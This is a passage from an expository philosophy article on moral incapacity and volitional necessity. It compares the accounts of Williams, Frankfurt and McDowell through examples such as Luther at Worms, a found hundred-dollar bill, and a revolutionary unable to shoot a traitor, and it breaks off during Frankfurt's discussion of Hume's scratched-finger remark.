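# Moral incapacity, volitional necessity and the silencing of reasons

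## What does it mean to say that someone could not do a thing?

A moral incapacity is an inability to do something that comes from a person's character. The person could not do it even though she has the strength, means and opportunity, and nobody is holding her back. The term comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Harry Frankfurt and John McDowell described closely related phenomena in other words, and the three disagree about how to explain them. The subject matters to ethics because most theories treat choice as selecting among available options based on reasons, and here an option seems to be missing although nothing outside the person has removed it. It also matters to the debate about free will, because people usually give credit for good conduct on the assumption that the person could have behaved badly.

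The usual illustration is Martin Luther. In April 1521 he stood before the Emperor Charles V at the Diet of Worms, an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, and had to say whether he would revoke his books. He probably never gave the famous answer, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Christianity Today quotes the historian Scott Hendrix, who reports that the earliest printed version of the speech added the words, that nobody recorded them on the spot, and that most scholars have doubted them for almost half a century. In the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Luther and Emperor Charles V at the Diet of Worms (1521)*, Luther says "I cannot and will not recant" and ends "God help me. Amen." This plainer version may be better for philosophical purposes because it puts an inability and a refusal side by side. The inability is also conditional, since earlier in the speech Luther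 promises to be the first to throw his books into the fire if anyone convicts him of error from scripture. So he was able to recant, but not while his conscience still held the books to be true.

In *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, Zimmerman (1995) imagines Connie, who is walking down Main Street when she sees a young child screaming for help, with blood pouring from a gash in his head. The other pedestrians ignore him. Connie, amazed and horrified, rushes over to help. Doing anything else would have been unthinkable to her because she is compassionate. She doesn't argue with herself, whereas Luther went through his books group by group, with arguments for each, before he arrived at "cannot". An account of moral incapacity has to fit both cases or explain why one is different in kind.

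### What "I can't" may report

A woman whose friend is in hiding might say, "I can't tell the police where he is." She may simply not know. In that case she lacks the means, and learning where he is would remove the inability.

Or she knows and wants to tell, but panics and loses her voice in front of anyone in uniform. Williams calls this a psychological incapacity. Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (Perry and Herrera, 2013), describes two signs by which Williams recognises it. First, she would fail if she tried to speak, whereas a person with a moral incapacity does not try. Second, when she deliberates, she treats her panic as a fixed fact, as she would a broken leg, and plans around it, perhaps by writing a letter. Altshuler's example is an academic who knows he will be unable to write a paper a month before the deadline, and so does not consider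 whether to do it.

Perhaps, though, she is only very reluctant. She would hate to tell, but the threat of a month in prison would change her mind. Her "can't" then means "can't without feeling terrible". Zimmerman borrows a comparison from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which a loan officer says he can't approve a loan and means that he can't approve it without breaking the bank's guidelines. Approving it is plainly in his power. Zimmerman suspects that Luther's "cannot" was of this kind too, though he admits he has no proof.

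She may also have firmly decided last night to keep quiet. She can reverse that decision, even if it feels binding, and Williams, in a line that Altshuler quotes, holds that "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity".

Finally, she may consider that telling would mean handing over someone who trusted her, and find that she cannot do it. This incapacity is one of character. She will not try to tell and fail, and she cannot get rid of this incapacity by deciding to. It covers only what she does intentionally, so she might still give her friend away by accident if a detective follows her home.

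The hardest distinction to draw is between this last woman and the very reluctant one. Both stay silent, and an observer may be unable to tell them apart until the pressure on them rises. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* (Panizza, 2020) follows Williams in denying that "I cannot" is just a stronger way of saying "I really don't want to". Zimmerman is less sure. He thinks that finding an act unthinkable means having a very strong aversion to it, and that people can generally do what they are averse to doing.

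In *Moral incapacity* (1993), Williams points out that an inability can express a person's character and still be a failing, "a kind of feebleness". For example, the woman who could not give up her friend might also be unable to give up a friend who was planning a murder.

### Acts that are missing from the choice

Sometimes an act plays no part in a person's choice because it never occurs to him. In one of Panizza's examples, a man with a new knife does not think of trying it out on his neighbour. Williams mentions such cases mainly to set them aside, since a person cannot say "I can't" about something he has never thought of.

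A person can also think of an act and dismiss it immediately. Panizza cites interviews in which a researcher asked vegetarians and vegans whether they would eat meat at a dinner where refusing would cause great embarrassment. Most said they would refuse. One went further and said of eating a sausage or a steak, "I just couldn't." Panizza takes this answer to mean that the impossibility of eating meat excluded the embarrassment from consideration, so it was never weighed against concern for animals. Another guest might consider eating the meat a real option, weigh the host's feelings against concern for the animal, and decline on balance.

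Connie is in the same category as the guest who "just couldn't". She can see other people walking past the child and could describe the act in detail, so an act can be "unthinkable" in the sense used in this debate and still be imaginable. Panizza (2025), in *Deep Moral Disagreement and Unthinkable Possibilities*, explains the unthinkable as what a person cannot take as a practical possibility. She warns that public debate often uses the word as a more emotive way to say "very wrong".

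The line between dismissing an option and weighing it is less clear than these examples suggest. The philosopher Eleonore Stump imagines the biblical Ruth explaining why she will not leave her mother-in-law, Naomi. In the speech, as Zimmerman quotes it, Ruth knows all the prudent arguments for leaving, has "thought and thought about them", and concludes that she "just couldn't do such a thing". Zimmerman objects that Ruth evidently did deliberate about leaving, so it was an option like any other, and it is hard to see what calling it "out of the question" adds. Williams could answer that deliberation may be how a person discovers that an act is out of the question for her.

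Zimmerman also separates what a person finds unthinkable from what is unthinkable. Saying that Connie finds it unthinkable to walk past describes her as unable to treat it as a serious option. Saying that walking past is unthinkable is a moral judgement that it is appropriate for someone to find it so. Either can be true without the other. Many of Hitler's actions were unthinkable, although he presumably did not find them so. A snob may find it unthinkable to eat with his servants, although it is not appropriate to find it so. A person's reasons for finding an act unthinkable need not be moral. Zimmerman finds it unthinkable to torture his cat, and suspects that this has more to do with fondness and disgust than with principle.

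By "appropriate", Zimmerman means only that a person may find the act unthinkable without being open to moral criticism, not that everyone must find it unthinkable. It could be appropriate for Connie to find walking past unthinkable, and also appropriate for a second rescuer to regard it as an option, provided that he does not take it. So someone could be a good person without having this incapacity.

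### The dropped hundred-dollar bill

Whether a good person would have temptations to overcome is an old question, and the vocabulary for it goes back to Aristotle. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, explains the question with an example in which a man walking down the pavement drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing, and someone behind him sees it fall.

A virtuous person sees that a man has lost a hundred-dollar bill and that she can return it, and she does. A vicious person sees a chance to gain a hundred dollars and keeps the bill. If anyone suggested returning it, she would wonder why she should. Other people fall between these two. They agree with the virtuous person about what they ought to do but also want the money. Someone who resists that desire and returns the bill shows continence, which Aristotle ranks below virtue even though the owner gets his money back either way.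 Someone who gives in and keeps the bill, while still believing that she ought to return it, shows akrasia, or weakness of will.

The continent person and the akratic person agree about what they should do, but the akratic person fails to do it. The virtuous person acts as the continent person does, but without a struggle. When a continent person returns something she found and says "I couldn't keep it", she is probably reporting a struggle that she won. A virtuous person who says the same may mean it literally. A vicious person who keeps what she finds doesn't struggle either, so an easy conscience is poor evidence of virtue.

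### How the reason for keeping the money can lose

Suppose, for illustration, that the reason to return the bill has weight 10 and the pleasure of spending a hundred dollars is a reason of weight 3 to keep it. Everyone who returns the bill in some sense acts on the stronger reason, but the weaker reason can be defeated in quite different ways.

The simplest account is the overriding view, on which the 3 keeps its full value but the 10 outweighs it.

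Alternatively, the 3 keeps its value but the finder may not act on it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz introduced the idea of an exclusionary reason in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) quotes his definition, "a second order reason to refrain from acting for some reason". An ordinary, first-order reason counts for or against an act. A second-order reason concerns other reasons, and it always prevails when it conflicts with the reasons it covers, whatever their weight. Raz found such reasons in promises, orders, arbitrators' rulings and a person's own decisions. He seldom applied the idea to plain moral duties such as the duty not to steal, so in this version of the example the finder is a security guard who has promised her employer that her own gain will never decide what she does with things people drop.

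Moore distinguishes three things that "excluding" the 3 could mean: the guard must not act on it, it no longer counts in settling what is right, or she must not think about it. Raz accepted only the first, so the guard may still daydream about the hundred dollars as she walks over to the man. If he gives her the bill out of gratitude, she ends up with exactly what the 3 was a reason to get, but she has broken no promise, because she did not act for that reason.

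*Unthinkable actions* (2026) extends this idea to the whole subject. It defines an act as unthinkable for someone if and only if she judges that she should never treat any consideration as a reason for doing it, which is an exclusion without limits. Because unthinkability on this definition is a matter of judgement, and people can fail to live up to their judgements, someone might do what is unthinkable to her.

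The remaining possibility is that the 3 counts as 0, which McDowell calls silencing. The virtuous finder knows what a hundred dollars would buy, and if the money were a gift, it would give her a reason of weight 3 to accept it, but here it gives her no reason to keep it.

Temptation fits most naturally with the first two pictures. A reason that keeps its weight can still tempt someone, but it need not. Vigani grants that on the overriding view a person may follow the better reason quite effortlessly. Because of her promise, the guard must not act on the 3, but she can still want the money. If the 3 has gone to 0 in the finder's reasoning, nothing is left to tempt her.

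They also differ over regret in much the same way. If the finder's reason to keep the bill was outweighed or excluded, she has given up something she had a real reason to take, so some regret makes sense. If it was silenced, she has passed over no reason and has nothing to regret in the decision. Vigani argues that she may still be sorry to be poorer, as long as she does not treat her sorrow as a reason to have kept the bill.

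The difference is sharpest when the 10 shrinks. Suppose the owner lights cigars with hundred-dollar bills, so the reason for returning this one falls to 2. A finder who weighs her reasons should now keep the bill, because 3 outweighs 2. The guard should still return it, because her promise excludes her own gain, whether that gain counts for 3 or 300. But the promise excludes only her own gain, so if a stranger needed the money for a taxi to hospital, that reason could outweigh the 2. If the 3 is silenced, it counts for 0, and the finder should return the bill. But Vigani stresses that McDowell claims silencing only for situations with a clear requirement of virtue. If the owner turns round and calls out "Keep it!", the requirement is gone and the 3 immediately counts in full again. Whether the owner's cigar habit alone removes the requirement is a matter of judgement that arithmetic can't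 settle.

If the 3 is raised far enough, a finder who only weighs reasons would, at least in principle, accept the offer, so it is odd for her to say "I couldn't". A defender of weighing can reply that some reasons are so heavy that no realistic offer would outweigh them, and that this is all anyone means by "couldn't".

Williams, Frankfurt and McDowell each think that "could not" means more than this, and they explain it by different features of the agent. Williams explains it by her character, which shows in what she can conclude when she deliberates. Frankfurt places the limit in her will. On his view, Connie cares about such things in a way that leaves her unable to bring herself to will walking past. McDowell places the limit earlier, in how she sees the street, because only the child's need gives her a reason to act.

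## How can a person's own deliberation end in "I can't"?

A person who deliberates usually takes for granted what she can do, considers the reasons for and against each option, and chooses one. It is therefore odd that deliberation sometimes ends with her saying that she can't do something she was just considering. In two short papers, *Practical Necessity* (1981) and *Moral incapacity*, Williams tried to explain how this happens.

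The two papers describe much the same thing from opposite sides. Someone who concludes that she ought to do something has found it the best of her options. If she concludes that she must do it, she has found it the only one, because she could not do any of the others. Williams calls this "must" a practical necessity. It does not always involve a moral incapacity, as Altshuler shows with an example in Perry and Herrera's collection. Someone who must help a child gorge on candy can't gorge on it himself instead, but only because he can't do both. He has nothing against eating candy. But if he could not let the child eat enough candy to develop diabetes, it does follow that he must not let that happen.

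Williams uses "moral" very broadly, for whatever belongs to a person's character, and many of his cases have little to do with duty. In one, taken from Sophocles, the goddess Athena drives Ajax mad, and he slaughters the Greek army's sheep and cattle in the belief that he is killing its leaders. When he comes to his senses, he says that he is going "where my way must go", and he kills himself. Williams takes him to mean that, being the man he is, he could not go on living as someone who had done this. Ajax has no duty to die, and he does not mean that dying will get him something else he wants, as someone might say that she must leave to catch her train.

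### Whether the "can't" goes in or comes out

*Moral Incapacities* (Van Den Beld, 1997) begins with a scene from Erica Jong's novel *Fear of Flying*. Isadora's brother-in-law asks her for a sexual favour. She says that she can't, he offers to teach her, and she has to explain that she means she can't morally. He takes her "can't" to mean a lack of skill that he could fix by teaching her, when she means it as her answer to his request.

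Williams's account starts from a difference between psychological and moral incapacity. A person deliberating takes a psychological incapacity as given. If the woman whose friend is in hiding loses her voice in front of the police, she starts from that fact and plans around it. If her incapacity is moral, she starts by considering telling the police as one of her options. She thinks about prison, her children, and the fact that her friend told her where he was going because he trusted her, and she concludes, "I can't tell them."

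She brings her loyalty to this deliberation, but the loyalty alone does not determine the outcome. Altshuler gives the example of an honest butler who is asked by a constable whether his master is at home, and finds that he must say yes. Nobody could have predicted this from his honesty alone, since plenty of honest people don't feel compelled to be honest about everything. The butler has to apply his general honesty to this constable's question, and Williams thinks he does this by deliberating.

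Williams treats conclusions like "I can't tell them" as expressing intentions, which also explains why someone with a moral incapacity will not try to do the act. A person who tries to do something intends to do it, but a woman who has concluded that she can't tell them already intends to keep quiet. The woman who panics may fully intend to tell them, but when she opens her mouth, nothing comes out.

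For the same reason, someone with a moral incapacity can still do by accident what he could not do knowingly. A man who could not defraud his friend might sign a letter that has the same effect, without realising what it does. A broken leg, by contrast, prevents walking of any kind. Altshuler doubts that the contrast is so sharp. He thinks an intentional movement and an unintentional one are different actions, even if the hand moves in exactly the same way. If so, the man who signs unknowingly has not done the act he was incapable of, and moral incapacity is closer to physical inability than Williams supposed.

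A person who has concluded "I can't" can start from that conclusion the next time she deliberates. Suppose the police return a week later. The woman already knows that she can't tell them, so she thinks only about what to say instead. Williams calls an incapacity that works in this way an "excluder". She now resembles the woman who panics, since both treat telling as impossible and plan around it, but they got there differently. Williams holds that an excluder like the first woman's presupposes another deliberation "upstream", in which she ruled the act out, whereas nobody loses her voice by deliberating. So we can't tell which kind of incapacity someone has from how it functions in her thinking on a given day.

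A person to whom the act would never occur has not gone through any such deliberation. When other people say that he couldn't do it, they may be making a point about his character. Williams leaves this case aside because he wants to explain how such remarks relate to what people say about themselves.

### A decision that is also a discovery

When the woman concludes that she can't tell the police, she makes a decision and also discovers a limit on what she can do. The two rarely go together. Someone who chooses rice pudding over crème brûlée, to use Altshuler's example, only makes a decision. The woman may not have known that she was so loyal, or she may have known but not expected her loyalty to hold when the alternative was prison.

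Peter Winch had made a similar observation in an earlier essay, which Craig Taylor (1995) cites for comparison in his reply to Williams, also called *Moral Incapacity*. Winch discusses Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere court-martials a sailor who is innocent before God. Vere finds it possible, and even necessary, to have him hanged. Winch thinks that he would have found it impossible in Vere's place, and that neither of them need be mistaken. He writes that a person deciding such a case finds out "something about oneself", which does not hold for everyone in the same position. If that is right, "I can't" means more than "it would be wrong", since a person who judges an act wrong normally thinks it wrong for anyone in her situation.

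Williams explains how the woman can both decide something and be stuck with it. In a passage that Altshuler quotes, he says that moral incapacity is "explained through the will" but "not subject to the will". The woman's silence is explained through her will because the explanation has to mention what she cares about and what she concluded, unlike an explanation of silence caused by laryngitis. But if prison looks worse to her in the morning, she can't regain the ability to tell just by choosing to. At most she can work on herself. She might avoid her friend's family and dwell on his faults until, after some months, she finds that she could give him up.

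### The man who could not pull the trigger

In Taylor's counterexample, a revolutionary deliberates and decides to kill a member of his group who has betrayed it, but when the moment comes he finds that he cannot pull the trigger. As Altshuler summarises the case, all the deliberation supports shooting. If a moral incapacity has to be the conclusion of a deliberation, this man doesn't have one, because he concluded that he would shoot. Yet it is natural to say that he could not do it because of the kind of man he is.

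Williams had already left room for such a case in 1993, two years before Taylor's reply. He wrote that we can best picture a moral incapacity through the idea of "a possible deliberation by the agent", which the agent need not have gone through. Even when someone does reason her way to "I can't", the reasoning does not create the incapacity. If it convinces her, it does so because it is "the best expression of the dispositions that were there already". The revolutionary could have thought beforehand, "I have eaten with this man, he will be on his knees, and I can't shoot him", and it would have been true. He did not think this, and discovered that he could not shoot when he was already holding the gun.

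This lets Williams treat Luther and Connie as examples of the same thing. Luther worked through his reasons, while Connie ran to the bleeding child without reasoning about it first. But we can write out a line of thought from her compassion to "I can't leave him there", and she would recognise it as hers.

The revolutionary still poses another problem for Williams, because he seems to have tried and failed, which Williams regards as the mark of a psychological incapacity. If he tried to squeeze the trigger and his finger would not move, he is in the same position as the woman whose voice fails her, and Williams should say that his incapacity is psychological. But if he raised the gun, looked at the man, and never began to squeeze, then he set out to carry out an execution but never tried to shoot, and Williams can still say that his character stopped him.

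### Could a phobia pass the same test?

An account that requires only a possible deliberation may be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a woman with agoraphobia can't cross a town square. We could construct a deliberation for her too: the square is wide, there is nowhere to hide, something terrible might happen, so I can't cross it. It starts from a disposition she really has and ends in "I can't". If that were enough, her phobia would be a moral incapacity, and Williams would have lost the distinction he set out to draw. *Unthinkable actions* similarly requires any theory of the unthinkable to distinguish not doing something because it is unthinkable from not doing it because of an extremely negative psychological reaction.

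Altshuler adds the restriction that the person's dispositions must be able to motivate the conclusion rationally from her own point of view. The woman at the edge of the square knows that it is safe and does not accept that its width is a reason to stay on the pavement, so the deliberation would not convince her, however accurately it describes her fear.

But the revolutionary would not have been convinced either, because he had considered the matter and concluded that he should shoot. If the possible deliberation has to agree with a person's overall judgement, he fails the test along with the phobic, and Taylor's objection stands.

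Williams could require only that the person accept what stopped her as a reason, even if she thought other reasons outweighed it. The revolutionary can agree that the traitor's helplessness counts against shooting him, whereas the agoraphobic woman does not think the width of the square counts at all against crossing it. This weaker requirement separates the two cases and allows for people sometimes reasoning badly about what matters to them.

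Even a possible deliberation that the person would accept is not enough for a moral incapacity. The considerations in it must also be what actually keeps her from acting. Imagine a vegetarian who is convinced that eating animals is wrong and who also gags at the smell of meat. Her convictions support a deliberation that ends in "I couldn't eat that", and she would agree with every step, but it may be the gagging that stops her. To know whether she also has a moral incapacity, we would have to know what she would do if she couldn't smell the meat. Similarly, if a fear of loud noises stopped the revolutionary, he has no moral incapacity, whatever he thinks about helpless men.

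In practice the two explanations can be hard to distinguish. Van Den Beld presumes that most people are psychologically incapable of having sex with a dead body. He calls this "sheer impotence" and says that it has nothing to do with deliberation. It probably feels that way to most people, but many of them also think that the dead deserve respect, and their revulsion may partly express this respect. There may be no good answer to the question of which incapacity such a person has. Williams can accept some borderline cases, as long as he does not claim that imagining a deliberation will always settle them.

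### Is she thinking about her friend or about herself?

Williams's account of incapacity rests on his view of reasons, known as internalism. As Queloz (2024) states it in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, a person has a reason to do something only if there is "a sound deliberative route" to it from the motivations she already has. These include desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things. So the woman has a reason to keep quiet only if she could reach that decision by reasoning soundly from something she already cares about, such as her friend.

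In *Reasons and character*, Moreau (2005) objects that internalism turns a response to reasons into a report about one's own psychology. The woman thinks she has found that her friend's trust rules out telling. Moreau thinks that, on Williams's view, she has found only that she has certain motivations and that they have stopped her. An agoraphobic woman can discover the same about herself, so Moreau concludes that Williams can't properly distinguish a moral incapacity from a mental block.

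Moreau also considers why people sound inauthentic when they explain their actions by citing their own character. It is strange to say "I kept quiet because I'm a loyal person", even if it is true, but not to say "I kept quiet because he trusted me". On her view, someone who gives the second answer endorses a reason, while someone who gives the first only reports a regularity in her own behaviour. Moreau therefore understands character as a set of dispositions to respond to reasons that do not depend on a person's motivations. A person responding to such reasons is active because she holds herself answerable to them, and passive because she did not make them and they limit what she can conclude. This would explain why "I can't" is both a decision and a discovery, without making the discovery primarily about the person herself.

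Williams could reply, using a distinction Queloz draws, that deliberation can express a person's motivations without referring to them. Queloz compares this with sight. Nobody can see without eyes, but a person's eyes do not appear in her own field of vision. Similarly, the woman would not be moved by her friend's trust if she had no loyalty, but she thinks about her friend. Williams criticised people who focus on their own virtue, and called this "moral self-indulgence". In Queloz's account of the criticism, a generous person thinks about what someone needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys expressing it.

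This deals with part of Moreau's objection. Williams does not have to picture the woman studying her own psychology, and he can explain as well as Moreau can why "because I'm a loyal person" sounds wrong. They still disagree about people who lack her motivations. Suppose the friend also told a neighbour where he was going. The neighbour feels no loyalty to him, and no sound reasoning from anything the neighbour cares about would lead him to keep the secret. Williams would have to say that the neighbour has no reason to keep it. According to Moreau, the neighbour may have the same reason as the woman and be failing to respond to it. Both can agree that the woman could not tell and that the neighbour could, but they disagree about whether she has noticed something that he has missed.

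Van Den Beld mentions the possibility that a moral ground can move someone without any earlier connection to that person's motivations. This possibility fits Moreau's view better than Williams's. Perhaps the revolutionary had no mercy in him until he saw the traitor's face. Williams would have to reply that the mercy, or something that could lead to it, was there all along, unnoticed. That may be true, but it is hard to think of evidence that would count against it.

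### How much of her character is her own work?

Williams regards people as responsible for what they do out of moral incapacity. In *Practical Necessity*, as Altshuler quotes it, he suggests that an action can hardly be more fully a person's own than when it expresses her character. But character as Williams describes it includes desires and emotional reactions, which people don't normally choose. It is not obvious why expressing these should make an action her own.

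Part of the answer may be that people help to make their characters. Taylor takes Williams to mean by "character" something that "to some extent, we have chosen", and Altshuler develops the idea. A person takes up projects, deliberates about particular cases, and concludes that there are things she must do or cannot do. These conclusions then become part of the character she brings to her next deliberation. The woman may have kept a friend's secret at school after a good deal of hesitation, and another at work with less. When the police arrive, what she cannot do is partly the result of those earlier decisions.

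Altshuler nonetheless thinks that Williams gives character too much power over the will. He imagines a man who cannot refuse his beloved anything, even when she asks for money he would have to embezzle from the orphanage in his care. If this is a real moral incapacity, Williams seems committed to saying that it may outweigh the man's obligation to the orphans. A year later, the man thinks his beloved is too demanding and has noticed how much every penny matters to the children. He now wants to be able to refuse and is working on it. His inability has become a psychological incapacity because he no longer identifies with it, though he may be no better at refusing than he was before.

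The man's devotion had authority over him at first, but a year later his concern for the orphans does. Altshuler argues that anyone who knows such reversals happen should doubt whatever has authority over her now. He therefore thinks the authority of an "I can't" must come partly from the will itself. He suggests that constitutivism might explain this authority. On this view, anyone who acts is subject to certain norms simply because she is acting, much as anyone who plays chess is subject to the rules for moving the pieces. In David Velleman's theory, for example, an agent necessarily looks for actions that make sense given how she understands herself.

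Altshuler does not set out to defend constitutivism, and Velleman's norm does little to help with the example of the embezzler. Robbing the orphanage makes sense to the embezzler while he sees himself as a devoted lover, and stopping makes sense once he sees himself as the orphans' guardian, so he satisfies the norm both times. Still, the example shows that an incapacity can be part of someone's character without giving him good reason to go along with it.

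Van den Beld gives the will an even larger role. He thinks Williams makes moral incapacity too passive, like something that happens to people. According to Altshuler's summary, van den Beld points out that Luther asked for God's help, and argues that people need help to abide by their necessities. He concludes that these are principles people actively endorse rather than literal necessities. The argument is not conclusive, since Luther may have wanted help in facing what the Emperor would do to him, which he could need even if he was incapable of recanting.

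### Knowing before the test

A person who discovers that she "can't" do something may be mistaken. A woman who has never had to deal with the police may sincerely say that she could never inform on a friend, and then do it. Williams holds that no reward can overcome a moral incapacity, so if she informs for money, she was capable of it all along. Steinberg, in *Integrity as Incentive-Insensitivity*, extends this to rewards for reconsidering the commitment itself. On his view, a woman with a real incapacity would refuse money to inform on her friend, and would also refuse money to undergo hypnosis that would weaken her loyalty enough for her to inform later.

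The woman can't be sure of her incapacity in the way she can be sure of her height, because no one has received every possible offer. She does have some evidence, such as the smaller temptations she has resisted and how she feels when she imagines making the telephone call. And since her conclusion is partly a decision, she doesn't have to predict that she will stay silent. People usually know what they intend to do without studying their own record. But she learns only what she has decided this way. If she says that she can't make the call, she is also saying that she could not reverse the decision. Her intention is no evidence of that, because a firm resolution that she could reverse may feel just the same.

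The revolutionary made the opposite mistake. He had thought carefully about shooting and was sure that he could. His case suggests that sincere deliberation is not a very reliable way to discover one's own incapacities, even if Williams is right that they are best described as what deliberation could express. Thinking about a traitor during a meeting is different from standing in front of him with a gun. It might have helped if the revolutionary had deliberated more vividly, picturing the man's face and asking himself whether he could go on.

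Other people are sometimes better placed than the person himself to know what he can't do. Altshuler remarks that those who know a man well can predict that he won't defraud his friend about as reliably as they can predict that he won't fly by flapping his arms. The revolutionary's sister might have remembered that he could never drown the kittens and advised the group to send someone else.

Not every situation is a fair test of whether someone has an incapacity. The philosopher Gary Watson describes agoraphobics who manage to leave the house when it catches fire. He thinks this shows that extreme circumstances can overcome an incapacity, not that these people could go out all along. Williams similarly says that moral incapacities may give way under torture. So when the woman says "I can't tell them", she is not predicting that she would stay silent whatever anyone did to her. If she talks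 for a thousand pounds, she was wrong about herself, but if she talks under torture, she may not have been. It is less clear what to say if she talks to avoid ten years in prison.

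## How can caring about something make an act impossible to will?

A mother thinks carefully about whether to give up her child for adoption, concludes that it would be best, and decides to do it. When the moment comes to hand the child over, she finds that she can't. She has not changed her mind about what is best, and nobody is stopping her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses this example to illustrate volitional necessity, his term for a limit on what a person can bring herself to will.

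The mother is in much the same position as the revolutionary who could not shoot the traitor. Williams had to explain the revolutionary's incapacity by a deliberation he could have gone through but didn't. Frankfurt doesn't need such a deliberation, because he thinks the limits of a person's will depend on what she cares about, and that these limits need not match what she judges best. He developed this idea over several decades and brought its parts together in two Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2004).

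### Taking sides among one's own desires

A smoker wants a cigarette. Frankfurt calls this a first-order desire because it is for a thing, not for another desire. She may also wish she didn't want the cigarette, or want her desire to quit to determine what she does. These are higher-order desires, which Frankfurt thinks animals and small children don't have. He uses the term "wanton" for a creature that follows its strongest desire without caring which desire that is.

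Jech (2009), in *Wholehearted Love*, points out that a wanton could have the same conflicting desires as an unwilling addict and give in just as often. But the addict has sided with one of these desires, so she is defeated when she gives in to the other. When the wanton gives in, one desire was merely stronger than the other.

Frankfurt calls accepting a desire as one's own "identification". It usually takes no effort. People accept most of the desires they find in themselves, sometimes with approval and sometimes in "weary resignation". But a man may also have a sudden impulse to jump out of a window without really wanting to jump. Frankfurt compares the way such an impulse occurs in the mind to a muscle spasm, which happens in a person's body without being anything he does.

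Frankfurt denies that wanting to do something always gives a person at least a weak reason to do it, as many philosophers hold. He thinks a desire only gives the person the problem of whether to accept it or allow it no influence. He imagines finding in himself an impulse to kill a son he loves. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, but he thinks it would be preposterous to say that he has a weak reason to shoot and much stronger reasons not to. If we gave this supposed reason a weight, as with the reasons for keeping the hundred-dollar bill, it would be 0 from the start, because he does not identify with the desire.

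Frankfurt also uses identification to explain how a character can belong to the person who has it. Taylor and Altshuler pointed to the choices by which people shape their characters, but Frankfurt thinks that a person makes a trait her own by identifying with it now, whether or not she caused it. His view seems to allow that even traits someone else instilled in her on purpose can be her own. A man who made himself bad-tempered but now renounces his temper and struggles against it is to blame for having acquired it, but no longer for still having it.

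Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when she has no reservations about the desire that moves her. He thinks her will is then as free as anyone's could be, because it is the will she wants to have. This holds even if earlier causes determined her will, since those causes may happen to have given her the will she wants. In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, he observes that people in modern culture prefer to measure freedom by the range of options open to a person. By that measure, anyone who finds an act unthinkable has lost some freedom, but on Frankfurt's view she has lost none if she is wholeheartedly behind the limit.

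### From wanting to loving

People can be wholehearted about things that don't matter to them. Frankfurt's example is an idle wish to flick away a crumb. Someone may be quite content to act on this wish but wouldn't mind if it disappeared before he did. A person who cares about something, however, wants to go on wanting it. If the woman whose friend is in hiding found after a month that she hardly worried about him any more, she would think she had let him down, and might visit his family to remind herself of what he was facing. Caring is therefore a commitment that keeps a person's will unified over time.

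Frankfurt describes love as a kind of caring that a person can't begin or end just by deciding to. She cares about the good of what she loves for its own sake, and nothing else would do as a substitute. She may love a person, a country, a tradition or an ideal. Strong feelings often accompany love, but Frankfurt does not consider them essential to it. In *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), he sets romance aside as too confusing and takes parents' love for small children as the purest example. He thinks his own children are precious to him because he loves them, and that his love does not come from noticing how valuable they are. If they turned out to be "ferociously wicked", he might regret loving them, but he suspects he would still love them.

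According to Frankfurt, love creates reasons but isn't based on them. In his view, a lover can't help loving, and therefore can't help treating the fact that something would benefit his beloved as a powerful reason to do it.

Caring about something does not by itself make any act impossible. A father may count his daughter's concert as a powerful reason to leave work early and still stay at his desk. Frankfurt says that people can betray what they love out of "a shallow indulgence". An act becomes unthinkable only if no reason the person could accept would be enough to make her do it. Zimmerman reports that Frankfurt explains this by an aversion that keeps people like Connie from willing the act, and so from doing it. Agoraphobic people also have a strong aversion, but unlike Connie, they don't endorse it.

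It is also not obvious that love stops the mother. If adoption would be best for the child, disinterested concern for his good gives her a reason to go through with it. Perhaps she also can't help caring about bringing him up herself. In *To Will One Thing*, Jech (2013) describes conflicts in which each of two loves requires limits on the other, and this may be one of them. Her concern for the child's good would allow her to be his mother only as long as that was best for him, but her attachment to being his mother would rule out that condition.

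Connie's case needs a different explanation, because she had never met the bleeding child. Frankfurt distinguishes love from charity, in which any needy person will do. Connie would have run just as fast to any other child with a gash in his head, so she did not act out of love for this one. Frankfurt could say that she loves an ideal of how people should treat each other, or that her compassion is part of a more general human inability to be indifferent to certain things.

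### When the will refuses what judgement recommends

In *Rationality and the Unthinkable* (1988), Frankfurt takes an example from Anthony Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Lord Fawn learns that his fiancée may have been too intimate with another man. The witness is Gowran, who manages her estate and whom Fawn finds vulgar. Fawn thinks he ought to hear what Gowran saw, but when he has to question such a man about his fiancée, all his feelings revolt and he can't do it.

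Like the mother, Fawn still believes he should do something that he cannot will himself to do. We would ordinarily call this weakness of will, but it differs because a weak-willed person gives in to a desire that she could in principle resist. What stops Fawn need not be a moral reason, as with the snob who finds it unthinkable to eat with his servants.

The essay also responds to a suspicion about people who seem to have no fixed principles. *Book review*, an online summary of the collection containing the essay, explains that utilitarians think only well-being is good in itself, so any kind of act might be right in some conceivable situation. They may therefore seem unable to commit firmly to any other principle of conduct. Some people have had a similar suspicion about atheists, reasoning that everything is permitted if there is no God. Frankfurt replies that such a person's own nature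 may still make some acts unthinkable for her, and that this may save her from repugnant conclusions.

Suppose a utilitarian official calculates that torturing a prisoner would slightly increase total well-being, but finds that she can't give the order. If she miscalculated, we should be glad that she couldn't act on the result. But Fawn's inability only keeps him from learning something he needs to know, and the mother's may deprive her child of a better home. These examples show that people can be unable to will what they judge best, but not that it is usually right to refuse.

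### The world and the scratched finger

Frankfurt's main argument for calling some of these limits rational starts from David Hume's remark that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. Frankfurt agrees that a man with this preference makes no logical mistake and may reason as well as anyone else. But we would say that he must be crazy, and Frankfurt thinks we would mean it literally. The man is "volitionally irrational" because the defect is in his will.

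The man is volitionally irrational because he is ready to make a choice that the rest of us could not bring ourselves to make in any circumstances, not merely because his preference is unusual. Suppose he weighs the destruction of the world against a scratch on his finger and decides, on balance, to accept the scratch. He now makes the same choice as everyone else, but Frankfurt thinks there is still something wrong with him, because he had to deliberate. "Rationality does not permit us to be open-minded and judicious about everything", Frankfurt writes.

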